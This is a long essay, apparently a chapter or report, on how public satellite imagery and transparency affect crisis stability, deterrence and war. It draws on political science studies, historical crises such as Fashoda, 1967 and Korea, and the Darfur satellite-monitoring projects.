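Brown welcomed this kind of exposure. He argued that commercial images with one-metre resolution would have revealed the airstrips in Costa Rica and Honduras that supplied the Contras, the rebels the United States secretly backed in Nicaragua, and might have made that war impossible. Carson's argument is compatible with Brown's, because exposure may stop a government from beginning a covert intervention but make one already under way more dangerous.

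### What happens when cheating becomes public

Governments that catch others breaking international rules often keep the evidence to themselves. Carnegie and Carson (2015), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that they can have good reason to do so, because publicity may weaken the rules it is supposed to protect. In an early presentation, Carnegie and Carson (2014) compared this to findings in criminology that publicity about drug use and crime can encourage both. The paper's published version (2018) argues that publicity can weaken rules by raising the known rate of cheating and by making each violation look more threatening to other states.

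An invented example shows how the first mechanism could make an agreement collapse. Ten states have agreed not to station missiles near a border. Three are cheating, but the others know about only one. A fourth state will comply until it learns that three are cheating, a fifth until it learns of four, and so on. If a report exposes all three, the fourth state stops complying. Once that becomes known, the fifth stops too, and eventually no state complies. A government with the same evidence could have confronted the three in private.

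A website may change what happens before that choice arises, though it can't settle the choice itself. If the three states had expected photographs of their missiles to appear within days, they might never have deployed the missiles. Steady monitoring would also show that seven states were keeping their word. The danger seems greatest when coverage suddenly improves and exposes years of violations at once.

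A government that discloses intelligence can also lose its sources. Riemer and Sobelman (2019) describe in *Coercive Disclosure* how an adversary whose secrets appear in public looks for the leak and closes it, and if the source was a person, that person may die. A government can sometimes avoid this by giving its evidence to an international organisation that will keep it secret. Publishers of commercial satellite images have less to protect. Dehqanzada and Florini (2000) pointed out in *Secrets for sale* that governments could share such images freely, since doing so didn't reveal what their spy satellites could see.

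They also noted that an outside publisher can damage someone else's sources. Many countries didn't bother to hide from American spy satellites. They might start hiding once their regional rivals could get commercial pictures, and the United States would then lose information it had been getting. Continuous publication makes this problem worse, because the subject can learn from each post what to cover up.

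### The value of looking weak

In late November 1950 the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese troops had entered North Korea, but China had sent over 300,000. They faced more than 440,000 troops under the United Nations. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) describes how the Chinese troops marched along mountain roads and hid every man, animal and piece of equipment by day. Those who had to march in daylight froze when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. On 24 November General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas, but a Chinese counterattack defeated it.

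If China wanted to keep the Americans away from its border, it might have done better to show them the 300,000 men. Slantchev's explanation for hiding them is that a strong state wants its opponent to think it is strong while they bargain but weak if they fight, and it can't have both. In his model, one side knows whether it is strong or weak and makes a demand. The other side either accepts the demand or rejects it and fights, and it can spend resources to prepare before fighting.

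Suppose a strong side wins 90% of wars against an unprepared opponent and 60% against a prepared one, while a weak side wins 20% and 15%, respectively. Each side loses 5% of the prize's value by fighting, and the opponent loses another 10% by preparing. Preparing raises the opponent's chance of winning by 30 percentage points against a strong side but only 5 against a weak one, so it is worthwhile when the opponent thinks the chance of facing a strong side is above 20%.

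| Strong side's choice | Share demanded | Chance of war | Opponent if war comes | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal its strength | 75% | 88% | Prepared | 57.4% |
| Pretend to be weak | 39% | 40% | Unprepared | 57.4% |

These numbers, invented for illustration, satisfy Slantchev's conditions for an equilibrium. The strong side does equally well whether or not it pretends to be weak, so it sometimes does each. If the opponent initially puts the chance that its rival is strong at 40%, the strong side pretends to be weak 37.5% of the time. If the strong side's chance of beating an unprepared opponent rises from 90% to 95%, it pretends only 30% of the time. Surprise is now worth more, but the opponent also has more to fear from being caught unprepared, so it prepares on weaker evidence.

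Accurate pictures published before the bargaining would remove the pretence. The opponent in the example would know it faced a strong side and would accept the demand for 75%, so there would be no war and the strong side would do better too. The strong side can't achieve this by boasting, because a weak side could make the same claims, but an independent publisher's pictures might achieve it.

Korea fits the example less well, because American aircraft might have bombed the Chinese columns once they were exposed, before they could fight. An outside publisher would therefore have helped deterrence only if China could reveal its army and still keep most of it. A publisher that photographed the empty roads by day and reported no build-up would have made the American mistake worse. Schelling warned that inspectors prove little by finding no preparations, and the same is true of a machine that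 checks every hour.

### Monitoring that also shows where to aim

A state that promises not to arm can let inspectors confirm that it hasn't, but the inspectors will also learn other things. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. An arms control deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would prefer to use what it has learned to attack.

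Their condition for deterring a cheat works as follows, with invented numbers and leaving out the small discount for delay. A secret weapons programme has a 20% chance of success in a given period. Success would be worth 10 points more than punishment, and the effort costs half a point, so cheating brings an expected gain of 1.5 points. Discovery would cost the state the benefits of the deal, worth 3 points. The rival will discover the programme if it succeeds, because the new weapons will be obvious, or if monitors catch it first. If monitors catch a fraction τ of unfinished programmes, cheating doesn't pay when

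(0.2 + 0.8τ) × 3 ≥ 1.5,

which means that τ must be at least 37.5%. If inspections that thorough would also make an attack on the inspected state too tempting, no deal is possible. Without that side effect, some level of monitoring would always make a deal work, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining inspections couldn't convince Washington that the programmes had stopped, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war. American suspicion had some basis, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers agreed to limit large warships,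 which spies could count without inspections.

Public satellite images extend this kind of counting to any large force kept outdoors. Two governments in a crisis could agree to pull their tanks back 50 kilometres and check the withdrawal online, without inspectors. But the images would also show where the tanks had parked. Vaynman applied the same concern, that information that verifies an agreement can also reveal targets, to new technology in a Belfer Center seminar, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*.

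In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that feels too exposed can shut out the inspectors, but a state can't do that to a foreign satellite company. If the company delayed publication, it could still confirm that the tanks had left the border while giving them time to move again. The delay wouldn't protect runways and fuel depots, which can't be moved.

### Disclosure as a threat

Governments also publish intelligence to pressure others. Riemer and Sobelman call this coercive disclosure and trace Israel's frequent use of it to 2010, when the army published a map of Hezbollah's deployment in a Lebanese village. The next year, officials gave The Washington Post a map showing 950 installations, many of which Israel would have bombed if war had broken out that day. Some Israelis objected to giving away targets that had been so hard to find, but the army hoped that revealing them would deter a war.

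Israel can use such a map to threaten Hezbollah without stating the threat. The map shows Hezbollah what Israel knows, and Israel's record of attacking first suggests what might follow. A government can also release secrets a few at a time and stop when the other side gives way. Riemer and Sobelman see a similar method in Turkey's campaign against Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. The United States and Britain have also publicised intelligence about Russia. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* dates the start of that campaign to January 2017, and it continued up to the 2022 invasion.

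Disclosure brought Israel modest results. In September 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed the United Nations a map of three sites in Beirut where, he said, Hezbollah was converting rockets into precision missiles. A senior Israeli intelligence official told Riemer and Sobelman that Hezbollah emptied the sites within days. But it found new ones and continued the work, and international pressure fell short of what Israel wanted. Riemer (2022), in *First an Inch, then a Mile*, adds that disclosure can weaken deterrence, cause escalation, draw ridicule and politicise intelligence. Some of these effects can damage the disclosing state's credibility, which it needs if its next threat is to be believed.

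The same map is much less coercive when a company or website publishes it, because the publisher has no air force, has demanded nothing, and won't stop publishing if Hezbollah gives way. But a rival that suspects a government arranged the post has to guess what that government is demanding.

A disclosure that makes no demand can help a leader save face. Riemer and Sobelman note that a target can easily defy a private warning, while a public one is hard to ignore. A public warning is also hard to obey without seeming to submit. A general who moves missiles after a hobbyist posts their location looks careful, but moving them after an enemy prime minister points them out on television looks like defeat. Continuous coverage can also help leaders save face if both sides withdraw, because each can point to pictures of the other's convoys leaving. If only one side withdraws, the coverage documents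 its entire humiliating retreat.

However, neither government controls when an automated site publishes evidence of a violation. The evidence may appear on the morning two foreign ministers are due to sign an agreement, and they then have to explain to their publics why they are signing anyway.

### The 1990s dispute over commercial satellites

Much of this argument predates the technology. In 1994 the US government allowed three companies to launch sharper imaging satellites than any it had licensed before. Brown called the two camps in the resulting dispute techno-pessimists and techno-optimists. The pessimists wanted tight controls because they feared that rivals would use the images to pick targets, that rich states would see more than poor ones, and that terrorists would buy images. Brown, an optimist, predicted "no place for tank brigades to hide" and expected competition to cut prices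 until even the poorest states could watch their borders.

Dehqanzada and Florini took a middle position, though they expected more good than harm. They agreed that images would deter some attackers, but noted that not all aggression depends on surprise and that images show behaviour but not intent.

Early experience with commercial satellite imagery was inconclusive. The head of Space Imaging, which had launched the first commercial satellite with one-metre resolution, told Satellite Today (2000) that "not much has happened from a national security standpoint" after seven months of operations. In AFCEA's *We All Live in a See-All World*, Florini said the threat to American forces was exaggerated.

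Dehqanzada and Florini expected customers to wait 25 to 40 hours for an image in the near future, but in February 2026 MizarVision was posting aircraft positions from the same morning. They also said that attempts to control access to images were "bound to fail" because too many countries would own satellites. Chinese companies have sold AI-labelled images of American forces, which supports this prediction for unilateral controls, although a government can still delay or restrict the images its own companies sell.

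Brown was largely right that big build-ups would become visible. Reporters counted the tankers and radar planes in Saudi Arabia before the bombing of Iran began. But both the build-up and the attack went ahead anyway. Brown had conceded that transparency wouldn't stop two nations determined to fight, but would force them to do it openly. The United States also reportedly positioned warplanes as a distraction, which fits Dehqanzada and Florini's forecast that commercial imagery would encourage deception.

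His prediction of equal information has partly come true. Anyone can open World Monitor for free, but understanding an image takes skill, and acting on it takes forces that many states lack. Dehqanzada and Florini reported an estimate that government imagery analysts were wrong 90% of the time during their first three years. They traced the news media's misreading of the Indian test site to Newsweek, which mistook an animal pen for the site of a nuclear explosion. In 1992 the European, a newspaper, presented an Algerian airbase as a nuclear research complex and printed the picture upside down and backwards. No such mistake had caused grave harm by 2000, but Dehqanzada and Florini thought it optimistic to expect that luck to continue.

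The pessimists were also right to worry about armed groups, though the tool was different. The Houthis found merchant ships through the ships' own radio broadcasts, which cost far less than satellite pictures did in the 1990s.

The predictions that matter most for crisis stability are harder to check. An attack that a government abandons because it expects exposure may leave no public trace, so nobody can directly count the wars that satellites prevented. Dehqanzada and Florini also warned that widely available information would put leaders under "relentless pressure to act quickly". The political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord looked for such harm in seven historical crises.

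## Historical comparisons and statistics on transparency and war

Finel and Lord picked seven crises in which neither side wanted war. The earliest led to the War of 1812, and the latest was the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Four ended in war anyway, including those of 1812, 1914 and 1967. If openness keeps the peace by clearing up misunderstandings, it should have helped in just these cases. The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, a summary of Finel and Lord's 1999 article, reports that openness often made the crisis worse. Its effect in 1914 was unclear, and in one crisis a lack of openness seems to have allowed tensions to ease.

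### Speeches, newspapers and missed signals

Comor (2002), in *Power and Conflict in the Age of Transparency*, quotes Finel and Lord's definition of transparency from a book they later edited. The definition covers information about a government's capabilities as well as its preferences and intentions. But when Finel and Lord described a country in 1898 or 1967 as transparent, they were referring to its politics, meaning that it had a free press and outsiders could follow its leaders' arguments.

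In 1967 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could read a great deal about Israel. Press reports emphasised Israeli leaders' most belligerent statements but also described a public divided over how to respond. Finel and Lord argue that Nasser could find support in this information for whatever he already believed. He assumed that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain.

But Israel could not wait long. It had to call up its reserves to match Arab numbers, and Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, points out that keeping reservists from their civilian jobs risked economic collapse. Israel attacked on 5 June. A satellite picture of the reservists' camps would have confirmed to Nasser that Israel had mobilised, but he would still have had to work out how many weeks its economy could sustain the mobilisation.

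Openness can hide a signal by surrounding it with others. Suppose a government wants to settle, and its ambassador says so once. In the same week, the rival's embassy collects 40 newspaper stories, 30 of them about legislators and generals who demand war. If the rival can't tell who speaks for the government, the ambassador's message is just one of 41 items to weigh. In *Fewer Secrets, Fewer Wars?*, Lord gives a real example of the opposite mistake, underestimating a rival's willingness to fight. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein saw weak support in Congress and among the American public for driving his troops out of Kuwait, and concluded that the United States was unwilling to fight a costly war.

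In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, Britain and France came close to war over territory in the Upper Nile Valley. Newspapers in both countries routinely printed views that no minister had authorised. They also played up threats and played down conciliatory remarks. The main policymakers managed to ignore this pressure and kept negotiating in secret, but the two countries avoided war only because France accepted a humiliating defeat. Finel and Lord think that without transparency the crisis might never have happened, or would at least have ended sooner and with less bitterness.

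Seven cases are too few to show how often openness does harm. Finel and Lord chose crises that had already become serious, so they would have missed any dispute that openness calmed early. They also had to judge how each crisis would have gone if outsiders had known less, and someone else could reach the opposite conclusion about Fashoda, since two open societies avoided war there.

In both 1898 and 1967, the harm came from what people said and had little to do with the exposure of military forces. By Slantchev's reasoning about mobilisation, a count of tankers is better evidence than a speech. Secret negotiations like those that helped at Fashoda would still be possible today, because satellites can't reveal diplomatic cables. But World Monitor also carries news feeds, so a government that relied on it would see speeches as well as tanker counts.

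Lord later also warned, in a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Limits of Transparency*, that information about other states' military capabilities may reveal their vulnerability and encourage strong states to attack weak ones. This danger is separate from noise and grows as the information gets more accurate.

### Open states start fewer conflicts

Finel and Lord studied crises, but statistical work can also compare how often open and closed states get into conflict in the first place. *What you don't know can hurt you* (2013) makes this comparison using original data on foreign media's access to each country between 1982 and 1999. Governments that gave more access were less likely to initiate conflict.

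They were also less likely to respond to trouble at home by using force abroad, which political scientists call diversionary conflict. This may be because rivals who can see that a leader is in trouble avoid giving that leader a pretext.

The media data don't show whether openness caused the peace. Lord suggests that peace, or at least the desire for it, may lead to openness, and that governments could become secretive again if the world grew more dangerous. A government that plans to attack its neighbour has good reason to expel foreign reporters from the border first. It would then appear in the data as a closed state that started a conflict, even though the planned attack caused the closure.

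Satellite companies don't need a state's permission to observe it, so they can expose one that would have kept out every foreign reporter. Such a state may behave quite differently from one that chose to be open.

### Pairs of states with satellites

The closest statistical evidence on the exposure of military forces comes from Early and Gartzke's *Spying from Space* (2021). Using data from 1950 to 2010, they tested whether a pair of states was less likely to have a bloody dispute when one or both owned reconnaissance satellites.

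The outcome Early and Gartzke studied was the high-casualty militarised interstate dispute. In a militarised dispute, a state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force against another. The standard database had about 2,300 of these disputes when Lindley described it in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006). Most are much smaller than wars, and Early and Gartzke wanted only the serious ones.

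They found that serious disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential aggressor or the potential target had satellites, and that the effect was especially strong when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they add that satellite owners were less likely to be attacked even after allowing for each state's material power, the distance between the two, their alliances and any continuing rivalry.

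"Significantly" means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, not that the difference is large. Serious disputes are also so rare that even a large proportional reduction may prevent only a few. A world of 190 states has 17,955 pairs of states. If, hypothetically, 2 pairs in every 10,000 had a serious dispute each year and satellites halved that rate everywhere, they would prevent about two disputes a year, though one of those might have been a great war.

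Early and Gartzke's explanation is that satellites keep working even when everyone knows about them, whereas spies have to hide because a government that discovers them can stop them. A state planning an invasion therefore knows that its rival is watching, and may choose diplomacy instead. The rival, less worried about being surprised, has less need to prepare a preemptive attack.

Disputes were rarer when the potential aggressor owned satellites, even though satellites also help an attacker find targets. Early and Gartzke's explanation is that a military advantage usually leads to concessions instead of war if it is obvious to everyone and hard to undo. By contrast, a government whose spy discovers a weakness is tempted to exploit it while it lasts, because the victim would repair it if it learned of the discovery.

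A published image of fighters on a runway meets only half of this condition, because everyone can see the aircraft but their owner can move them within hours. A rival is therefore tempted to act on the information quickly, as it would be with a spy's discovery. Early and Gartzke's argument applies better to things that change slowly, such as the number of armoured brigades a country has or the location of its ports.

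Their explanation also allows for a grim peace, in which a stronger state can see that its neighbour is defenceless and the neighbour gives up territory without a fight. Such a case would not appear in the data as a serious dispute. France's retreat at Fashoda would count as a success by the same measure.

Early and Gartzke think earlier researchers found so little connection between technology and war because governments adjust to new weapons before anyone fights. A state with a better weapon becomes more willing to fight, while its rival becomes more willing to give way, and the two changes can cancel out in the statistics. They chose to study satellites because they expected less of this cancelling.

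### How often fear of attack has started a war

If satellites work partly by making preemption less tempting, the benefit depends on how often states preempt. According to Betts, the political scientist Dan Reiter found in 1995 only three cases in about a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack in 1967. The 1914 and 1967 cases were also among Finel and Lord's seven crises, and in 1967 the more open of the two countries struck first.

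Betts thinks only Israel was clearly right to attack. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran, and the evidence that the Arab states were preparing to attack was about as good as such evidence gets. China feared that American forces would move against it once they reached the border, a fear Betts considers almost certainly mistaken. In 1914 the great powers' war plans depended on mobilising fast and attacking, so once one began to mobilise, the others felt they had to follow.

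Reiter's count is evidence that a published picture is unlikely to set off a war by itself. Governments have faced many frightening crises and have almost never acted on the fear that Schelling modelled.

Betts argues that preemption is rare because governments can seldom be sure whether an enemy's preparations are aggressive or defensive. If so, better information could remove one restraint on striking first. He notes that American forces would have been justified in attacking the Japanese carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor, had they been able to find them. Today they very likely could find such a fleet. Early and Gartzke would answer that Japan might not have sent the carriers if it had expected them to be found.

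For images to deter an attack, the attacker only has to expect that someone will notice its forces moving. To justify preemption, a government needs good evidence that those forces are about to attack and a way to reduce the damage by striking first, conditions that Betts calls "two big ifs". A label such as World Monitor's "STRIKE CAPABLE" does not establish either condition.

Lindley counted something broader than Reiter did and arrived at a much larger number. He took the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997, each with more than 1,000 battle casualties. Existing databases record which state made the first attack in strength and which states were revisionist, meaning they wanted to overturn the status quo. Lindley reasoned that a state content with the status quo would attack a revisionist only if it felt threatened.

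| Attacker | Target | Wars | Preemptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Revisionist | 15 | Almost certainly |
| Content | Content | 2 | Probably |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Possibly |
| Revisionist | Content | 53 | No |

Between 15 and 26 of the wars, or 19% to 33%, were therefore preemptive or preventive. To narrow the range, Lindley compared the attackers' strength. In the 15 clearest cases, the attacker had on average 45% of the two sides' combined power, compared with 70% for revisionists that attacked contented states. Adding the 11 doubtful wars to the 15 clear ones raised the average only to 48%, about what it would be if eight of the 11 were also preemptive or preventive. His best estimate was therefore 23 wars, or 29%.

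The estimate depends on the 11 wars being a mixture of the two types, each with its usual balance of power. They could instead have been ambitious attacks by states that were weaker than usual. Lindley himself called the figures "suggestive, not definitive".

Lindley's count is compatible with Reiter's. The databases contain no useful information on how imminent a threat was, so Lindley couldn't separate preemptive wars from preventive ones, in which a state attacks because it expects to be worse off later. All three of Reiter's wars could be among Lindley's 23, with the rest preventive. Betts, too, considers preventive wars common if one accepts the reasons attackers give.

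Coding rules like these also produce some strange results. The Vietnam War counts as preemptive or preventive because the databases treat the United States as the attacker and North Vietnam as the revisionist. The two databases Lindley used disagree about who started 22 of the 79 wars, and one set of rules, applied strictly, makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. Lindley did not recode such cases, so that nobody could accuse him of choosing his results.

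Reiter's count may also understate the harm done by first-strike advantages. Fearon argued that these advantages more often narrow the range of peaceful deals than eliminate it. If two states then fight because one misjudged the other's resolve, a historian will probably attribute the war to misjudgment, even though a first-strike advantage, such as one created by exposed airfields, may have contributed.

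### Problems of selection

Counts of wars leave out the ones that nearly happened. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American bomber command was on hair-trigger alert, and Betts mentions the episode as one that could have turned out like 1914 or worse. Reiter's total of three cases doesn't include it. A single different decision in 1962 would have raised that total by a third and changed how people interpret it.

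Crises that never formed are even harder to count. Iakhnis and James (2019) introduce a dataset of near crises in *Near crises in world politics* and observe that scholars know much more about why some crises become wars than about where crises come from. Early and Gartzke partly avoid this problem because their data include pairs of states that stayed at peace. But such data cannot distinguish a year in which a government abandoned an invasion for fear of discovery from a year in which it never thought of invading.

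For decades only rich and powerful states could build reconnaissance satellites, and those states differ from others in many ways that affect war. Early and Gartzke controlled for material power, but the usual index of it, which Lindley describes, combines population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending, and omits nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had both nuclear weapons and satellites for most of the period, so nuclear weapons may explain their avoidance of war better than satellites do.

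This matters most for Early and Gartzke's strongest result, which concerns pairs in which both states had satellites. For much of the period there were very few such pairs, most prominently the superpowers. Following the same pair before and after each state acquired satellites would be more convincing, because many of the pair's other characteristics would stay the same. Even then, a state may buy satellites when it expects trouble with a neighbour, which would make satellites look more dangerous than they are. It may also buy them when it has grown rich and cautious, which would make them look safer.

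Owning a satellite also differs from publishing its images. A president who saw something alarming in a secret image could think about it for a week without having to explain the delay. When a website publishes the same image, the president's critics see it too. Still, public images, like satellites owned by both sides, let two countries watch each other. If this mutual observation made Early and Gartzke's pairs of satellite owners so peaceful, free images could extend the benefit to countries that will never launch a satellite.

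Early and Gartzke write that newer commercial satellites should further reduce the likelihood of major conventional conflicts, but they acknowledge that their data, which end in 2010, include only about a decade in which high-quality commercial imagery was widely available. Wilson (2021) cites a US Air Force report that counted 666 reconnaissance and remote-sensing satellites in orbit by mid-2018, belonging to 38 countries. The number of non-American satellites had roughly tripled in ten years. Companies that use AI to label satellite images and release them the same day came later still. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Gartzke and Early still held that spying from space makes aggression less useful.

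Statistics of this kind are also poorly suited to questions about timing. Suppose a government attacks six days earlier than planned because a company has posted pictures of its bombers. Diplomats could have used those six days to prevent the attack, but a dataset that records only whether two states had a serious dispute that year would have the same entry either way.

### How both findings can be right

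Finel and Lord found that openness often worsens crises, while Early and Gartzke found that satellites are associated with fewer serious disputes. The two studies looked at different kinds of information. Nasser was trying to work out what Israel's politicians intended, whereas a satellite owner mainly learns where the other side's forces are. But even if both studies had examined military images, both results could still be correct.

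Suppose that 100 disputes become crises in one decade and 20 of those crises end in war. In the next decade, websites publish images of every military build-up. Fear of discovery prevents half of the crises, but noise and public anger raise the share that end in war to 30%, so the remaining 50 crises lead to 15 wars. Someone who compares the two decades, much as Early and Gartzke compared pairs of states with and without satellites, will find that exposure made war less common, but someone who studies only the crises, as Finel and Lord did, will find that each became 50% more likely to end in war.

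These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the overall result. If exposure prevented fewer than a third of the crises, there would be more wars than before.

A government already in a crisis can no longer benefit from the crises that exposure prevented. In the example, its chance of war has risen from 20% to 30%, however peaceful the decade turns out to be. Its situation is therefore closer to Finel and Lord's seven cases than to Early and Gartzke's thousands of pairs, although the seven cases are much weaker evidence about how large the added danger is.

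## Experiments on how publics and armed forces respond to exposure

Comparisons of past wars can't fully separate the effect of exposure from other differences between the countries. Experimenters can isolate the effect of a piece of information by giving it to people chosen at random and withholding it from the rest. If the groups are large, a later difference in their opinions almost certainly comes from the information. Nobody can randomly assign satellite coverage to governments during a crisis, so experimenters study stand-ins such as ordinary voters. Evidence from closer to the battlefield comes from Sudan, where campaigners twice published satellite images, hoping armed forces would hold back if they knew the world was watching.

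### Pictures that contradict a president

After meeting the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un in 2018, President Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that there was "no longer a Nuclear Threat" from North Korea. Within months, news outlets showed commercial satellite images of 13 hidden missile bases. After a second summit broke down in February 2019, think tanks published images of North Korea rebuilding a missile site it had partly dismantled. Trump himself had to acknowledge that the country had expanded its arsenal.

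In *Private Eyes in the Sky*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) use this episode to introduce the "disclosure decision", a term they coined. They thought scholars of secrecy had too often assumed that governments control this decision. They used survey experiments to test how commercial satellite images affect public support for leaders and their foreign policies. The images shifted opinion and, depending on what they showed, weakened or strengthened the effect of similar information from the government.

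Few voters can check a claim about foreign missiles, so they rely on what others tell them and how far they trust the source. A picture can make them more or less likely to believe the claim. In an invented example with no picture, a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that North Korea has stopped building missiles, and the president announces that it has. The voter believes a president would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so the announcement raises the estimate to 60%.

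A company then publishes a picture of a working missile base. The voter thinks such a picture would appear 50% of the time if building had continued, but only 5% of the time if it had stopped, since a photograph can be old or an analyst can misread it. The picture is ten times as likely if the president is wrong, so the odds that the president is right fall from 3:2 (60%) to 3:20 (13%). A picture of a dismantled base would instead raise the voter's estimate, because the voter would expect one 50% of the time if building had stopped and 20% of the time if it hadn't.

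| What the company publishes | Estimate if the voter partly trusts the president | Estimate if the announcement carries no weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 50% |
| A dismantled base | 79% | 71% |
| A working base | 13% | 9% |
| A working base, labelled by unreliable software | 43% | 33% |

In the last row, the software mistakes ordinary buildings for missile bases so often that the voter would expect such a picture 25% of the time even if construction had stopped. A clear picture leaves the voter nearly certain regardless of their trust in the president, but that trust matters more when the label is unreliable.

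Real people may not discount unreliable labels this carefully. An experimenter could test this by showing the same image to three groups. One group would see it without labels, another with an analyst's labels and the third with a computer's labels. Telling some of the people who see labels how often the labels are wrong would show whether they take errors into account.

Trust in the government may also depend on how it treats its own secrets. Maxey and Butler argue in *Documents and democracy* (2025) that abuse of classified documents damages confidence in democratic institutions as well as approval of the president. They tested this with survey experiments that varied the type of document. If they are right, a president in such a scandal would find it harder to reassure the public about an ambiguous picture.

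Voters sometimes learn of a crisis from a published image before their government has said anything about it. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos recall in an article for Good Authority that the Kennedy administration's control of spy-plane photographs helped it keep the early days of the Cuban missile crisis secret, even during an election campaign. They write that commercial images can mobilise public pressure for or against confrontation. A president who wanted time to negotiate might welcome a picture of an idle airfield but fear one of crews loading bombs.

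They also describe how governments can benefit when someone else publishes sensitive information. After private researchers revealed Chinese missile silos in 2021, the US military could all but confirm the discovery without exposing its own sources.

### From voters to leaders

Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos's experiments are relevant to crises because democratic leaders often consider public opinion when they make foreign policy. A president with better satellites than any company's may learn nothing from a published picture, but will still have to deal with voters who have seen it. Survey experiments can measure the start of that public pressure, but they can't show how a general staff or a government without competitive elections would react to the same picture.

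The experiments also can't show whether public pressure would arrive in time. In the earlier example of two states with bombers on open airfields, a government might have to decide within hours whether to scatter its aircraft or attack. Public opinion would matter in those hours mainly through ministers' guesses about it. A crisis with a build-up over several weeks leaves time for voters to see the pictures and for legislators to demand a response.

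People in an experiment see what the researcher shows them, but many people in a real crisis would never see the image. McAmis, Sim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 99 people in the United States about satellite imaging and privacy and found that most didn't know commercial imaging satellites existed. An estimate from a sample that small can easily be off by ten percentage points, even if the sample is random. Still, many voters would probably learn of an image from a politician or news presenter who also told them what to think of it. Two politicians could use the same image to argue for opposite policies, which an experiment with one image and one caption would miss.

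### Twelve villages in Darfur

By 2007, the war in Darfur, in western Sudan, had lasted four years, and the Sudanese government was refusing to let in United Nations peacekeepers. That June, Amnesty International (2007) launched a website, Eyes on Darfur, and invited people around the world to watch 12 villages through satellite images. It wanted to show the government that outsiders were watching. Brookings' *Satellite imagery augments power and responsibility of human rights groups* quotes an Amnesty analyst who said the "real purpose" was deterrence.

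Nobody had yet attacked the 12 villages. Project officials chose them because their location near water or other resources put them in danger, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Satellites Aid Darfur Human-Rights Efforts* (2007).

The website did not keep all of the villages safe. Amnesty International's *Darfur* (2009) reported that attackers had at least partly destroyed several of them, and it documented attacks on four between January 2008 and March 2009. The project had also listed the Negeha region of South Darfur as at risk. In December 2010, attackers reportedly burned the villages of Negeha and Jaghara and drove more than 7,000 people from their homes. Amnesty International and its partners compared satellite images from before and after the burning and identified 819 damaged structures.

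These attacks don't show that the monitoring failed, since there might have been more without it. Comparing these villages with the rest of Darfur wouldn't show whether the monitoring worked either. Amnesty chose villages in unusual danger, so they might have been attacked more often than the average village even if the monitoring had protected them somewhat. A fair comparison needs unwatched villages that faced the same danger before the website opened, with similar access to water and a similar distance from the fighting.

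Grant Gordon of Columbia University studied the question in a dissertation project that began in 2015. His summary, *Monitoring conflict to deter violence*, describes research at three levels: worldwide trends, the Darfur villages, and the decisions of individual members of the Congolese army. Gordon asks whether Amnesty's monitoring reduced violence, but the summary gives no result.

Twelve villages would be a very small sample even with a perfect comparison group. If similar unwatched villages had a 20% chance of attack over those 15 months and monitoring made no difference, four or more of the 12 watched villages would still be attacked about 21% of the time. If the chance was 50%, four or fewer would be attacked about 19% of the time. So four attacked villages would be weak evidence that monitoring did harm in the first case, or that it gave protection in the second. Both calculations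 assume that the attacks were independent, and the evidence would be weaker still if a single offensive hit several neighbouring villages.

Amnesty told the government that it was watching the villages "around the clock", but it published the images of attacks from early 2008 to March 2009 only in autumn 2009, at least seven months after the last attack. A commander who cared about publicity might have worried about eventual prosecution, but not about pictures appearing while his troops were still in the village. Campaigners tried much faster publication about a year later.

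### The Satellite Sentinel Project

In December 2010, about two weeks before southern Sudan voted on independence, the actor George Clooney and the activist John Prendergast launched the Satellite Sentinel Project. They hoped monitoring threats to civilians along the contested border would help prevent a return to full-scale war. The satellite company DigitalGlobe supplied images, and the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative analysed them in 24-hour cycles. Its staff matched the images with reports in English, Arabic and other languages, sorted by time and place. World Monitor now combines data feeds in a similar way, but automatically.

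Raymond, Davies and colleagues (2013), who ran the project's operations and analysis for its first 18 months, describe this work in *While We Watched*. When an object in a picture looked like a tank, they measured it, compared it with tanks that the armed forces in the area reportedly had, and described it as "consistent" with a particular type, never simply as a tank. They could still be wrong about what was happening, because they had no reliable way to confirm it on the ground.

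The analysts found evidence of mass graves in Kadugli while killings there were reportedly continuing, and they detected Sudanese forces moving to attack civilian areas in Blue Nile state. But Raymond and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't show that the project had changed the consequences facing the armed forces or the policymakers who might have restrained them. The project had drawn public attention but had not led to timely or robust action.

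That verdict deserves some weight because it comes from people who had good reason to report a success. The Daily Beast describes an offensive in the Nuba Mountains, in South Kordofan state, that went ahead even though the project had predicted it from satellite images. The violence displaced some 25,000 civilians in four days. Like Amnesty, though, the project had no comparison group. It monitored one border during one conflict and couldn't count attacks that commanders had called off.

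Raymond and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak response. First, many people saw the project as biased against Sudan's government, a complaint the researchers concede had some merit. The Enough Project, the advocacy group that handled publicity, was campaigning against President Omar al-Bashir's government while it released the analysts' findings. Second, foreign governments had their own intelligence, including better satellite images, so they may have learned little from the findings or reached different conclusions.

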